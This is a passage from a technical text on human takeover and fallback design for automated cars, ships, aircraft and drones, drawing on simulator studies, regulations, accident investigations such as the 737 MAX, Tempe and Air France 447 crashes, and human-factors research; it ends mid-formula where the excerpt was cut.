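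Most of the evidence on takeover times comes from driving simulators. Participants let the simulated car drive, often while they read or use a phone, and researchers measure how long participants take to brake, steer or switch off the automation after an alert.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The studies' mean takeover times averaged about 2.7 seconds but ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations, and more slowly if they were holding a device or looking at another task. They also responded faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. That is a problem for designers, because a real driver's first takeover request may come after months of uneventful driving.

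Takeover times also vary widely between people. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton measured how long 26 drivers took to resume control in a simulator when there was no immediate danger. The median was about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had been monitoring the car and about 6 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest responses in both conditions took more than 20 seconds. Some of these drivers may have taken their time because there was no emergency, but a takeover request for a routine exit from the operational design domain (ODD) will not look like an emergency either.

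A driver can take over quickly without having understood the situation. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' notice. Those with five seconds decided faster but generally made poorer decisions. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers could need 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. If a designer counts the takeover as complete when the driver's hands reach the wheel, T_MR leaves out most of that time.

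Hands on the wheel show that a driver can steer, but not that the driver has seen the lorry in the next lane or knows why the car issued a takeover request. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* were at their posts throughout and still did not know where the ship was.

### How quickly captains reach the bridge

There is much less evidence for ships. In September 2025, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues published a survey of 47 master mariners, *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*. They treated an ordinary ship as a stand-in for an autonomous one, because a resting captain has handed the ship to someone else and, when the phone rings, has to get to the bridge and work out what is happening.

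On average, the captains estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 minutes for a routine call. The correlation between the captains' estimates and their experience was close to zero.

The survey also asked about specific calls:

| Type of call | Average time to arrive and understand | Average time available |
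|---|---|---|
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful emergency | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

On average, captains seem to have had about five minutes to spare, even in the most stressful cases. But the average time needed and the average time available can't show how many captains arrived too late, because a captain who needed six minutes and had four is averaged with colleagues who needed two and had fifteen.

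Wróbel and colleagues infer from the similar response times that captains hurry to the bridge and judge the urgency there. The much longer estimate for routine calls suggests that captains do come faster when told something is an emergency. An automated alert therefore needs to make the urgency clear from the start.

Nine of the captains gave an emergency time of five minutes, and eight of them had last served on container ships, which are fast. At 18 knots, a ship travels 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes. An alert given when another vessel is two miles away could leave the captain with very little room to turn.

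The source of the information also made a difference. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains rated the handover from the officer on watch as effective, but only 18 rated the bridge's alarms and messages as effective. Eleven rated the alarms as ineffective. On a ship with nobody on watch, the captain would have only the alarms, at least at first.

These figures are useful as a rough guide, but they are too weak to set a safety limit. The captains estimated their times from memory, and Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and can hardly be representative. A shore operator would also have no stairs to climb, which shortens T_MR, but no officer to explain what had happened, which probably lengthens it.

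### Planning for slow responses

The M in T_MR stands for maximum, and designers should be wary of replacing it with a mean. Suppose that half of all drivers respond within 2.5 seconds, and that the rest form a long tail of slower responses. A log-normal distribution, which often fits reaction times reasonably well, gives these results if the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.6:

| Time allowed | Drivers who respond too late |
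|---|---|
| 3.0 seconds (the mean) | 38% |
| 6.7 seconds | 5% |
| 10.1 seconds | 1% |
| 16.0 seconds | 0.1% |

If a system allowed only the mean response time, more than a third of these drivers would respond too late. Even with the 10-second limit, drivers would respond late to 10,000 in every million requests.

No time limit is long enough for everyone, because a driver may have fainted, so the designer chooses a percentile of response times and relies on the fallback for the remaining cases. The right percentile depends on how dangerous the fallback is. A ferry can hold position in a quiet fjord fairly often without much danger, but a car that stops in the fast lane creates a new hazard each time.

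Small studies provide little information about the slowest people. If the 47 captains were a random sample, then at 95 per cent confidence, up to about 6 per cent of captains could be slower than the slowest one surveyed. The measurements also have to match the conditions of use. A one-hour experiment with alert volunteers cannot establish T_MR for an operator at 4 a.m. whose attention has drifted and whose skills may have faded.

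### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for automated lane keeping systems, which can drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The text that UNECE published with the regulation's 01 series of amendments requires "sufficient time" for a safe transition to manual driving. It does not give a figure for that time, but it does set several others:

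- The system must escalate its takeover request within 4 seconds.
- If the driver does not respond, the car may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop, no earlier than 10 seconds after the request.
- After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

The 10 seconds is the minimum time that the car normally waits before it starts to stop by itself. It does not guarantee that the driver will have that long before anything dangerous happens, though people sometimes read it that way. During the wait, the system has to keep driving and remains responsible for avoiding foreseeable and preventable collisions.

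For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, the system must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres during a 10-second wait. It then needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most the system should normally aim for in this manoeuvre. The request therefore has to come at least 524 metres, or about 19 seconds, before the event, unless the car slows down while it waits. For an unplanned event, the system must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, which may leave much less time.

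The regulation also addresses the risk that a driver takes the wheel without understanding the situation. After a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive. It can check whether the driver is looking mainly at the road, is looking at the mirrors or has turned their head towards the driving task. A driver can also override the system by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The attention checks are better than a hand sensor alone, although a driver can look straight at a hazard without recognising it.

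Before any takeover request, the car has to check that the driver is available, using at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate movement, each no more than 30 seconds old. If the system judges the driver unavailable, it can give a warning for up to 15 seconds before it must issue a takeover request. A driver who loses consciousness just after the last sign could therefore go 45 seconds without a request, and 55 seconds before the car begins to stop. This delay is acceptable only because the car can handle the traffic in the meantime.

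For ships, the call for "ample time" comes from section 8.7.4 of IMO's MASS Code. Under section 8.7.2, the crew and remote operators should also "always be able and prepared" to take over. Together, these sections can sensibly be read to mean that someone must always be able to take over within the T_MR that the designer has declared. Taken literally, section 8.7.2 would rule out a sleeping crew, but people who were always ready would hardly need ample time.

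Two other provisions help clarify what "ample" means. Section 10.7 calls for software that lets people take control in a time frame that minimises risk, and section 13.4 lists an alert for when a critical system is *about to* exceed its ODD. An alert at the boundary may be too late, so the software has to predict when the ship will reach it.

The lack of a number is defensible, because twenty minutes would be excessive for an operator already at the console and one minute would be too short for a crew in bed. But without a number, a designer can call almost any interval ample. National authorities could prevent this by requiring T_DL and T_MR for each use case, with evidence for both.

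GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the UN's new regulation on automated driving systems as No. 185 and records late changes to its fallback requirements. A manufacturer that relies on a driver to take over should expect to defend its estimate of the takeover time in its safety case.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's assumption about pilots' response times passed certification, but two crashes showed it was wrong. The 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

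The US House transportation committee examined the assumption in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing had written in an internal document that a typical pilot would react to an unwanted MCAS activation in about 4 seconds, and that a reaction slower than 10 seconds would be catastrophic. T_DL was therefore about 10 seconds, and the design was safe only if even slow pilots could respond within that time.

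On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 was reading about 21 degrees too high. The false reading made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and the crew also received warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain raised it again with his trim switches, and MCAS resumed five seconds after he released them. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

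The captain reacted and kept the aircraft flying for several minutes. But the assumed response also included recognising a runaway stabiliser and cutting power to its motor, and this crew did neither. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. The evening before, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they eventually cut power to the motor and landed safely.

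On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. By then, Boeing had told airlines about the procedure, and the crew did cut power to the stabiliser's motor. They later restored it, apparently because the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB found that Boeing's tests had simulated the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. The test pilots therefore had one problem to diagnose, without the shaking column and conflicting instruments. The NTSB recommended that Boeing reassess its assumptions about pilots' responses, taking into account all the alerts a failure could produce. It also recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation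 regulator, develop better ways to validate these assumptions and set standards for tools that help pilots identify the most important failure.

The FAA required software changes and new training before the aircraft could return to service. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree significantly. It also activates only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The crew therefore no longer has to respond within 10 seconds when a single sensor is faulty.

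## Allowing for limits of attention, skill and trust

A person can have enough time and still fail. The first 737 MAX crew fought the aircraft for several minutes without cutting power to the stabiliser's motor. To intervene successfully, people have to notice the problem, understand it and take the right action. If they manage each step nine times in ten, given that the previous one went well, the whole intervention succeeds only 73 per cent of the time:

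0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

Extra time mainly helps with understanding. It does little for someone who isn't looking, and it can't restore a skill that has faded.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation tends to weaken the person it relies on. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

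Her argument starts with designers who regard operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which are often rare and difficult. They also lose the routine work that used to keep them in practice. When they have to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual even though lack of practice has left them with less.

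Monitoring has a similar problem. A company installs a computer because the computer makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. If the computer is faster and uses more factors, the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack them. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

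The paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, some of which found that automation helped. In one, people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In another, pilots reported that an autopilot let them plan further ahead in an emergency. The argument applies best to automation that does nearly everything for long periods. It is a poor reason to switch off working automation when a person is already busy.

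### Attention, trust and awareness

*Vigilance* is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Norman Mackworth tested it in the 1940s, with radar operators in mind. Participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and had to respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26 per cent in the second and 28 per cent in the fourth.

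Bainbridge concluded from such studies that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That is a little too strong, since Mackworth's participants still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps after two hours. But missing about one in four is a poor result for a safety function, and the jumps came about 24 times an hour, whereas a remote operator might wait months for a real sensor failure.

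People also watch less closely when they trust the automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had participants steer a cursor and manage fuel by hand while automation monitored a set of gauges. Participants detected 82 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 per cent when it was constant. Those whose only task was to watch the gauges detected nearly all the failures.

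The participants could evidently see the failures, but gave their attention to tasks that seemed to need it more. This is sensible most of the time, so over-trust is hard to train away. Under-trust leads people to ignore correct alarms or switch off automation that is working. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators switching it to manual control.

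Someone who is not in control also loses track of the situation. Operators at manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people a computer adviser for navigation decisions and then made it fail. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide and understood the situation less well, even though they had taken in the same basic information. A test that only checks whether an operator saw the right display would miss this effect.

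Remote operators have the further disadvantage of not being at the scene. Parr, Harvey and colleagues point out that these operators need situational awareness without being overloaded with information. The researchers also think a remote operator is unlikely to understand a collision quickly enough to change anything in its first moments.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a set route. According to the NTSB, the operator in the driver's seat was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

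The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then variously as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could reduce the force of a crash but not prevent it, and relied on the operator to intervene. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking.

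The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. The car was travelling at 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, and was some 112 metres from Herzberg when it detected her. A driver who took 2.7 seconds to react and then braked at 6 metres per second squared would have stopped in 87 metres. This assumes the driver could have seen her as early as the sensors did, which is less certain at night, even on a lit road.

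The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. One crash cannot show how much of her distraction was complacency and how much was rule-breaking, but Uber should have planned for both. It had a camera pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed what they did. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. A second operator could have watched the road, or at least noticed the phone.

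After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, began monitoring attention in real time and made Volvo's emergency braking available again. It told investigators that its new software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact. The software change matters most here because it would work even if the operator looked away.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots were at the controls and tried to solve the problem.

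The original fault was small, according to the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigator. The left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds and the right-hand one for 61 seconds at most. The engines and controls worked throughout. The standard response was to hold a known nose angle and engine power until the correct speed readings returned.

Instead, the co-pilot who was flying made large, abrupt inputs and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and left its safe flight envelope in less than a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. He had not seen what had happened, and his colleagues could not explain it. The crew never identified the stall,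 and everyone on board died less than five minutes after the ice blocked the probes.

#### Surprise and skill

The BEA considered surprise a normal reaction for any crew and thought it largely explained the first sharp input. It found the continued pulling much harder to explain. The pilot may have been concentrating on keeping the wings level, or following a display that indicated he should raise the nose. He may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast.

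This pilot had flown 368 hours in the previous six months, with only 16 landings. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where the controls need gentler handling, or to deal with unreliable airspeed readings there. As Bainbridge would have predicted, long experience had given them very little practice at the manual flying they suddenly had to do.

The two pilots at the controls of Air France flight 447 had both practised a loss of reliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. In that exercise, the displayed speeds differed but no warning messages appeared. During the flight, many messages appeared, and the crew did not connect them with the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

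#### Too many alerts

An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning starting. The warning screen listed several consequences of the fault, including the loss of automatic thrust. There was no message that the airspeed readings were unreliable, although the computers had detected a discrepancy between them.

The stall warning was confusing. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. Lowering the nose was the right move, but when the pilot later did so, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

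People under a heavy workload can fail to hear a sound, especially if it conflicts with what they see. An operator who does not answer an alarm may therefore have failed to hear it rather than chosen to ignore it.

#### Other crews

The BEA compared 17 similar events to assess whether another crew would have done the same. Those crews also found the situation hard to analyse. They rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and many considered the stall warning inconsistent with everything else. But they survived, and some began by controlling the nose angle and thrust.

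This comparison suggests that misunderstanding the fault was common, so it would be a mistake to blame only the crew of flight 447. The misunderstanding was also usually survivable, because a crew could keep the aircraft steady without diagnosing the fault correctly. The BEA observed that the safety model relied on pilots to control the flight path first and then identify the fault. On flight 447, the crew lost control of the flight path, which made diagnosis impossible.

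### When people rescue the automation

Accident reports give a one-sided picture of human ability because most of the accidents people prevent leave little trace. Hoem and colleagues note that greater autonomy may bring accidents that a person in control used to prevent.

Lufthansa flight 1829 shows how a crew can prevent a disaster after sensors fail. On 5 November 2014, two of the Airbus A321's three angle-of-attack sensors froze as it climbed out of Bilbao. The flight computers accepted the two matching readings over the correct third one, wrongly determined that the aircraft was close to a stall and pushed its nose down. It lost about 4,000 feet. The pilots levelled off by pulling back on the stick, consulted the airline's engineers, switched off part of the air-data system and landed safely in Munich.

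On 7 October 2008, false angle-of-attack data made Qantas flight 72, an A330, pitch down twice over Western Australia. In the first and worse event, the aircraft descended 650 feet. More than 100 people were injured during the flight, but the pilots recovered both times, diverted to Learmonth and landed.

Both crews had plenty of height and could feel that the aircraft was doing something wrong. The Lufthansa crew could also ask for help once they had stopped the descent. A shore operator whose screen shows false but steady data would have no such physical cues. These rescues are a good reason to keep a capable person in the system, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many comparable faults people handled badly without causing an accident.

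### How well the remedies work

#### Cameras that monitor the driver

A camera can detect when a driver looks away. In the Tempe crash, an alert two seconds after the operator looked away would have come about four seconds before impact. On the same assumptions as before, the operator would still have hit Herzberg, but at about 21 mph instead of 39. An earlier alert would have helped more, but alerts that early would also annoy drivers who are only checking a mirror.

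A driver-monitoring camera cannot detect whether the driver understands what is ahead. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car then failed to respond to an obstacle, either a stationary car or a bag. Twenty-one drivers, or 28 per cent, crashed into the obstacle while looking at it. The researchers had told participants about the system's limits, but some still expected the car to act. Monitoring would have been valuable in Tempe, but it should not count as proof that a driver is ready to intervene.

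#### Regular manual operation

Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested which skills fade by putting 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varying the automation available. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control had held up fairly well, even among those who seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures.

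This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected physical skills to deteriorate, but it supports her concern about thinking skills. A ship's operator would therefore gain more from working out the ship's position without the usual display and planning the next leg than from steering for ten minutes along a clear channel.

#### Simulator training

Simulators let people practise failures that would be too dangerous to create on a real vehicle, but participants usually know what is coming. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots the same kinds of emergency in familiar and unfamiliar forms. The pilots' responses were prompt when an event matched their training, but slower and much more variable when it came unexpectedly.

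Varying training exercises seems to help pilots respond to surprises. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) found that pilots who practised with varied, unpredictable exercises did better in a later surprise test than those who practised in a predictable order. The study had only 20 pilots and tested them in the same simulator, so it cannot show how long the benefit lasts or how well it carries over to a real emergency.

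After flight 447, the BEA recommended compulsory, regular training in manual handling near a stall, including at high altitude. This training addresses a known gap in skills, but for faults that nobody has foreseen, Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies, since instructors can't simulate an unknown failure. One such strategy is to hold a safe course and speed before looking for the cause.

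#### Shorter watches

Mackworth found that alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely prevented the decline in performance. But each change of operator requires a handover. If the incoming operator needs 15 minutes to understand the situation before a 30-minute watch, they spend a third of their working time preparing. Very short watches therefore suit simple detection tasks better than supervising a ship in complicated traffic. A designer can also avoid the problem by having software watch for rare events and giving the person work that needs judgement.

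#### Secondary tasks

A second task can keep a bored person awake. In *The Interaction Between Highly Automated Driving and the Development of Drowsiness* (2015), Schömig, Hargutt and colleagues found that in a simulator, drivers with a quiz to answer stayed more alert than drivers with nothing to do. But other work can also draw attention away from the automation, as Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment showed.

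The task should therefore require attention to the vehicle. Comparing two independent position sources is a better task than writing down readings because, as Bainbridge remarked, people can record numbers without noticing what they are. Such a comparison could have exposed the fault on the *Royal Majesty*.

Designers might also add artificial failures to give operators more to detect, though Bainbridge warned that this would make operators distrust the system. Airport security uses a milder version, in which software adds images of weapons to X-ray scans and then identifies them as tests. A control room could do the same with simulated obstacles, provided that they could never hide a real one.

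### Can a crew always be "able and prepared"?

Under section 8.7.2 of IMO's MASS Code, the crew and remote operators should be able to take over at all times "without risk to the outcome of the task". No crew can meet that standard literally. The pilots of Air France flight 447 held valid licences, were in their seats and took over within seconds, but the aircraft still crashed.

The section is more useful as a requirement for evidence. "Able" concerns skill, authority and access to the controls, while "prepared" concerns attention and awareness. Other parts of the Code support both. Staffing levels should take account of fatigue, and watch duties should be designed to maintain "operational attentiveness". Operators should have enough time to establish situational awareness before starting a watch. Where practicable, each situation should produce no more than one alert. This might have greatly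 reduced the confusion among the crew of flight 447.

The Code does not specify how to measure attentiveness, how often to hold drills or how much manual practice an operator needs. It also lets national authorities count remote operation as sea service when they renew an operator's certificate. That is reasonable if the operator regularly handles ships, but someone who does almost nothing but monitoring could keep a valid certificate while losing the skills it is supposed to guarantee. Authorities could prevent this by asking how many of those hours involved direct control or realistic failures.

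Some emergencies will remain outside any training programme. Asplund and Ulfvengren (2022), in *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems*, argue that if an autonomous ship cannot bring itself to a safe state, its engineers must have overlooked or misunderstood the hazard. The operator then has to handle the problem without training or tools designed for it. The argument is slightly overstated, because designers sometimes deliberately leave a known but rare failure to the operator, but it describes the cases in which section 8.7.2 is hardest to satisfy. Asplund and Ulfvengren recommend closer contact between engineers and the people who operate the ships, so that engineers learn about such difficulties sooner.

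An authority could replace "always" with a success rate for failures that designers have foreseen, and check it through unannounced drills. If operators succeed in all of 59 independent drills, the authority can be 95 per cent confident that they fail less than 5 per cent of the time under those conditions. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent at the same confidence takes 299 successes in a row.

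## Deciding who handles each failure, and what the fallback is

Designers should assign people only the failures that nothing faster can handle, because a remote operator who passes every drill can still be the wrong choice when a failure leaves two seconds to act. The rule from Hoem and colleagues already puts help from infrastructure and nearby vehicles ahead of human intervention. It also makes sense to try spare equipment on board, and a fallback state that the vehicle can reach alone, before calling a person.

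### Four questions for each critical scenario

The designer takes each critical scenario and asks, in this order:

1. Can the remaining equipment keep the function going safely?
2. Can infrastructure or nearby vehicles supply the missing data?
3. Can the vehicle reach a fallback state alone?
4. Can a person respond before the deadline, T_DL?

The first question answered yes determines how the vehicle responds. If all four answers are no, the designer has to add equipment or shrink the operational envelope until the scenario can't arise.

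Every yes needs a time attached to it. Suppose a car's steering motor fails in a motorway bend with a radius of 500 metres, and the wheels straighten. At 30 metres per second, the car's distance from its intended path after t seconds is about:

(vt)² / 2R = (30t)² / 1,000 = 0.9t² metres

One second after the steering motor fails, the car is 0.9 metres off course, roughly the gap between a car and the edge of its lane. After 2.7 seconds, the average takeover time in simulator studies, it is 6.6 metres off course, or almost two lane widths. The driver can't be the backup for this failure, so the car needs a second steering motor that takes over within a fraction of a second.

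Data from outside the vehicle have to be fresh and independent of the original failure. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) describes 71 masts with cameras and communication equipment that track road users along the A39 motorway in Germany. A mast could alert a car to something its own sensors missed. But if the message takes half a second to arrive, a cyclist riding at 6 metres per second has moved 3 metres. Fog may also blind both the mast's cameras and the car's.

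Even if the vehicle can reach a fallback state alone, someone still has to find the fault and either return the vehicle to service or send a tow truck. This work has no safety deadline as long as the fallback state stays safe, so a person with a long T_MR can do it.

The table applies the questions to one failed sensor on each of four vehicles. The answers are illustrative, and each assumes clear weather.

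| | Robotaxi on a city street | Coastal ship nearing port | Metro train in a tunnel | Delivery drone over a suburb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed sensor | Front lidar | One of two radars | One of two speed sensors | Satellite receiver |
| Can remaining equipment continue? | Yes, slowly, if cameras and radar cover the road ahead | In open water, but not in the channel | Yes, on the other sensor | Briefly, using motion sensors and a downward camera |
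| Can outside data help? | Only at junctions with roadside sensors | Yes, if a shore radar covers the channel | Yes, trackside equipment detects which section the train is in | Rarely |
| Can it reach a fallback state alone? | Yes, by parking out of traffic | Yes, by holding position outside the channel | Yes, by braking to a stop | Yes, by landing on clear ground |
| Can a person respond in time? | Not to prevent a collision | Yes, with several minutes' notice | Yes, because a stopped train can wait | Perhaps, by video, if the link works |
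| Decision | Finish the trip slowly or park, then ask for help | Hold outside; an operator enters using shore radar | Continue to the next station, then leave service | Land at once, then alert the pilot |

The ship's column fills the gap in the earlier Trondheim fjord example, where nobody had permission to bring a ship into port on one radar. This arrangement still needs trials and approval, because relying on shore radar is a different job for the operator than working with two radars on board.

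Each time the answer is yes, the designer has to repeat the questions for the vehicle's new state. A train on its last working speed sensor has no backup, so it has to stop if that sensor fails.

### Stopping or carrying on

A *fail-safe* system moves to a safe condition when it fails, usually by stopping. A *fail-operational* system keeps working after a failure, often at lower speed or with fewer functions. Fail-operational designs cost more because a car that has to drive for another 30 seconds to reach the hard shoulder needs working sensors, computing, power, steering and brakes until it gets there.

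Stopping suits a metro because the signalling holds other trains back and nothing else uses the track, but it is still unpleasant for the passengers. Siow (2025) described walking passengers along the track as a last resort in a written answer to Singapore's parliament, *Reducing Necessity for Mass Evacuation of Passengers via Train Tracks During Incidents*. Trains cannot run again until everyone is off the track, so a disruption can last several hours. A stop between stations is also dangerous if there is smoke on board.

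A car that stops in a motorway lane risks being hit from behind. If the lane carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, 200 drivers will have to notice the car in ten minutes. A ship that stops its engines in a channel drifts with the current. A two-knot current carries it about 60 metres a minute, so it will run aground on a shoal 100 metres downstream in less than two minutes. To stop safely, the ship has to keep its thrusters running and track its position.

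An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, and a drone with rotors can hover only while its motors and battery last. If the motors fail at 60 metres, the drone reaches the ground in about 3.5 seconds. Hoem and colleagues cite estimates from the European aviation safety agency that a falling 250-gram drone has a 1 per cent chance of killing a person it hits, and a 600-gram drone has a 50 per cent chance. So for all but the smallest drones, the fallback has to control where the aircraft comes down.

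The right fallback therefore changes along the route. It may be acceptable for a robotaxi to stop in its lane on a quiet residential street, but on a motorway it should normally continue to a shoulder or an exit. If the fallback is "stop" in every row of the scenario list, the designer probably hasn't considered how the roads on the route differ.

### When a drone loses its link

A drone that loses its radio link may have nothing else wrong with it, but its pilot can no longer send commands. The operator therefore programs a response before take-off. A typical lost-link procedure runs as follows:

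1. Hover or circle for a short time in case the link returns.
2. Climb to a height that clears the obstacles on the planned route.
3. Fly to the take-off point or another chosen landing site.
4. Land there.
5. If the drone can't reach a landing site or is about to leave its permitted area, end the flight by landing immediately, opening a parachute or cutting the motors.

A fallback needs to be predictable because other people have to keep out of the way. In the United States, an uncrewed aircraft with a transponder can transmit the code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers to a lost link. The controllers can then keep other aircraft out of its way, provided that it follows the route its operator gave them.

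The third step requires the drone to know its position. A jammer that blocks the control link may also block satellite signals, so the drone can lose contact with its pilot and the ability to navigate home at the same time. It then needs a fallback that works without the link or the signals, such as landing on ground that its camera shows to be clear.

It also needs enough battery. A drone that flies at 12 metres per second covers three kilometres in just over four minutes, but takes 12.5 minutes against an 8-metre-per-second headwind. In that wind, a fixed reserve of five minutes would bring it down about 1.8 kilometres short, so the software should recalculate the reserve during the flight.

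Operators should expect to use these procedures often. Hoem and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1,000 flight hours between failures for drones, with power, ground control and navigation as the most common causes. At that rate, a fleet of 100 drones that each fly five hours a day would have about one failure every two days.

### Fallback states in the MASS Code

Under section 8.4 of IMO's MASS Code, designers should define in advance the conditions that trigger each fallback state, the actions involved and how the ship returns to normal operation. All of these must be testable. In a fallback state, the ship's response should avoid harming people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea. Section 8.5 calls for contingency plans in case the ship deviates beyond its fallback states.

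Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available "at any time during normal operations". Holding position with thrusters requires power and a reliable position fix. An anchor that the crew or an operator can release without the main power supply is a good independent alternative, but only where the water is shallow enough. In the middle of a deep fjord, the ship may have only one fallback state, or none if the power fails. Designers need to check which fallback states are available on every leg of the voyage.

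The Code also rules out "an intolerable risk" while a ship is in a fallback state, but it sets no threshold or time limit. A fallback state that is safe at first can become dangerous within hours. If a ship can hold position on its batteries for four hours and the nearest tug is six hours away, it will lose power before the tug arrives. Each fallback state should have a stated duration and a plan for what comes next.

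A ship should also be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state and for as long as it remains there. If a lost link caused the fallback, no message will reach the remote operators. A regular signal from the ship would help, because the control centre could treat its absence as an alarm.

Section 9.6.2 of the Code uses "fallback state" in a second sense, to mean reduced performance. A ship navigating on one radar could therefore be in a fallback state under that section and in a degraded state under section 8.3.3. The label matters because a ship in a degraded state may continue its voyage, but under section 8.4 a ship in a fallback state should be trying to return to its envelope. Until IMO corrects the wording, designers would do well to use "degraded state" for reduced performance inside the envelope and keep "fallback state" for the sense in section 8.4.

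Section 9.6.1 calls for redundant sub-systems that maintain a function even after "systemic or systematic failures". Two identical computers don't achieve this, because they share any programming errors. The backup has to differ in design or, better still, work on a different physical principle.

### How much redundancy is enough

The amount of spare equipment a car needs depends on what it has to do after a failure. Ferreira and Fallahi tested this in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (November 2026), using a computer model of a level 4 car with 18 components: eight sensors, two computers, two network paths, two power supplies and four steering and braking actuators. They modelled six conditions, including night, rain and fog, and calculated how much of each required capability the car retained after each failure, first overall and then separately for the front,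 rear, left and right.

Sensors with scores q₁, q₂ and so on combine as:

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…

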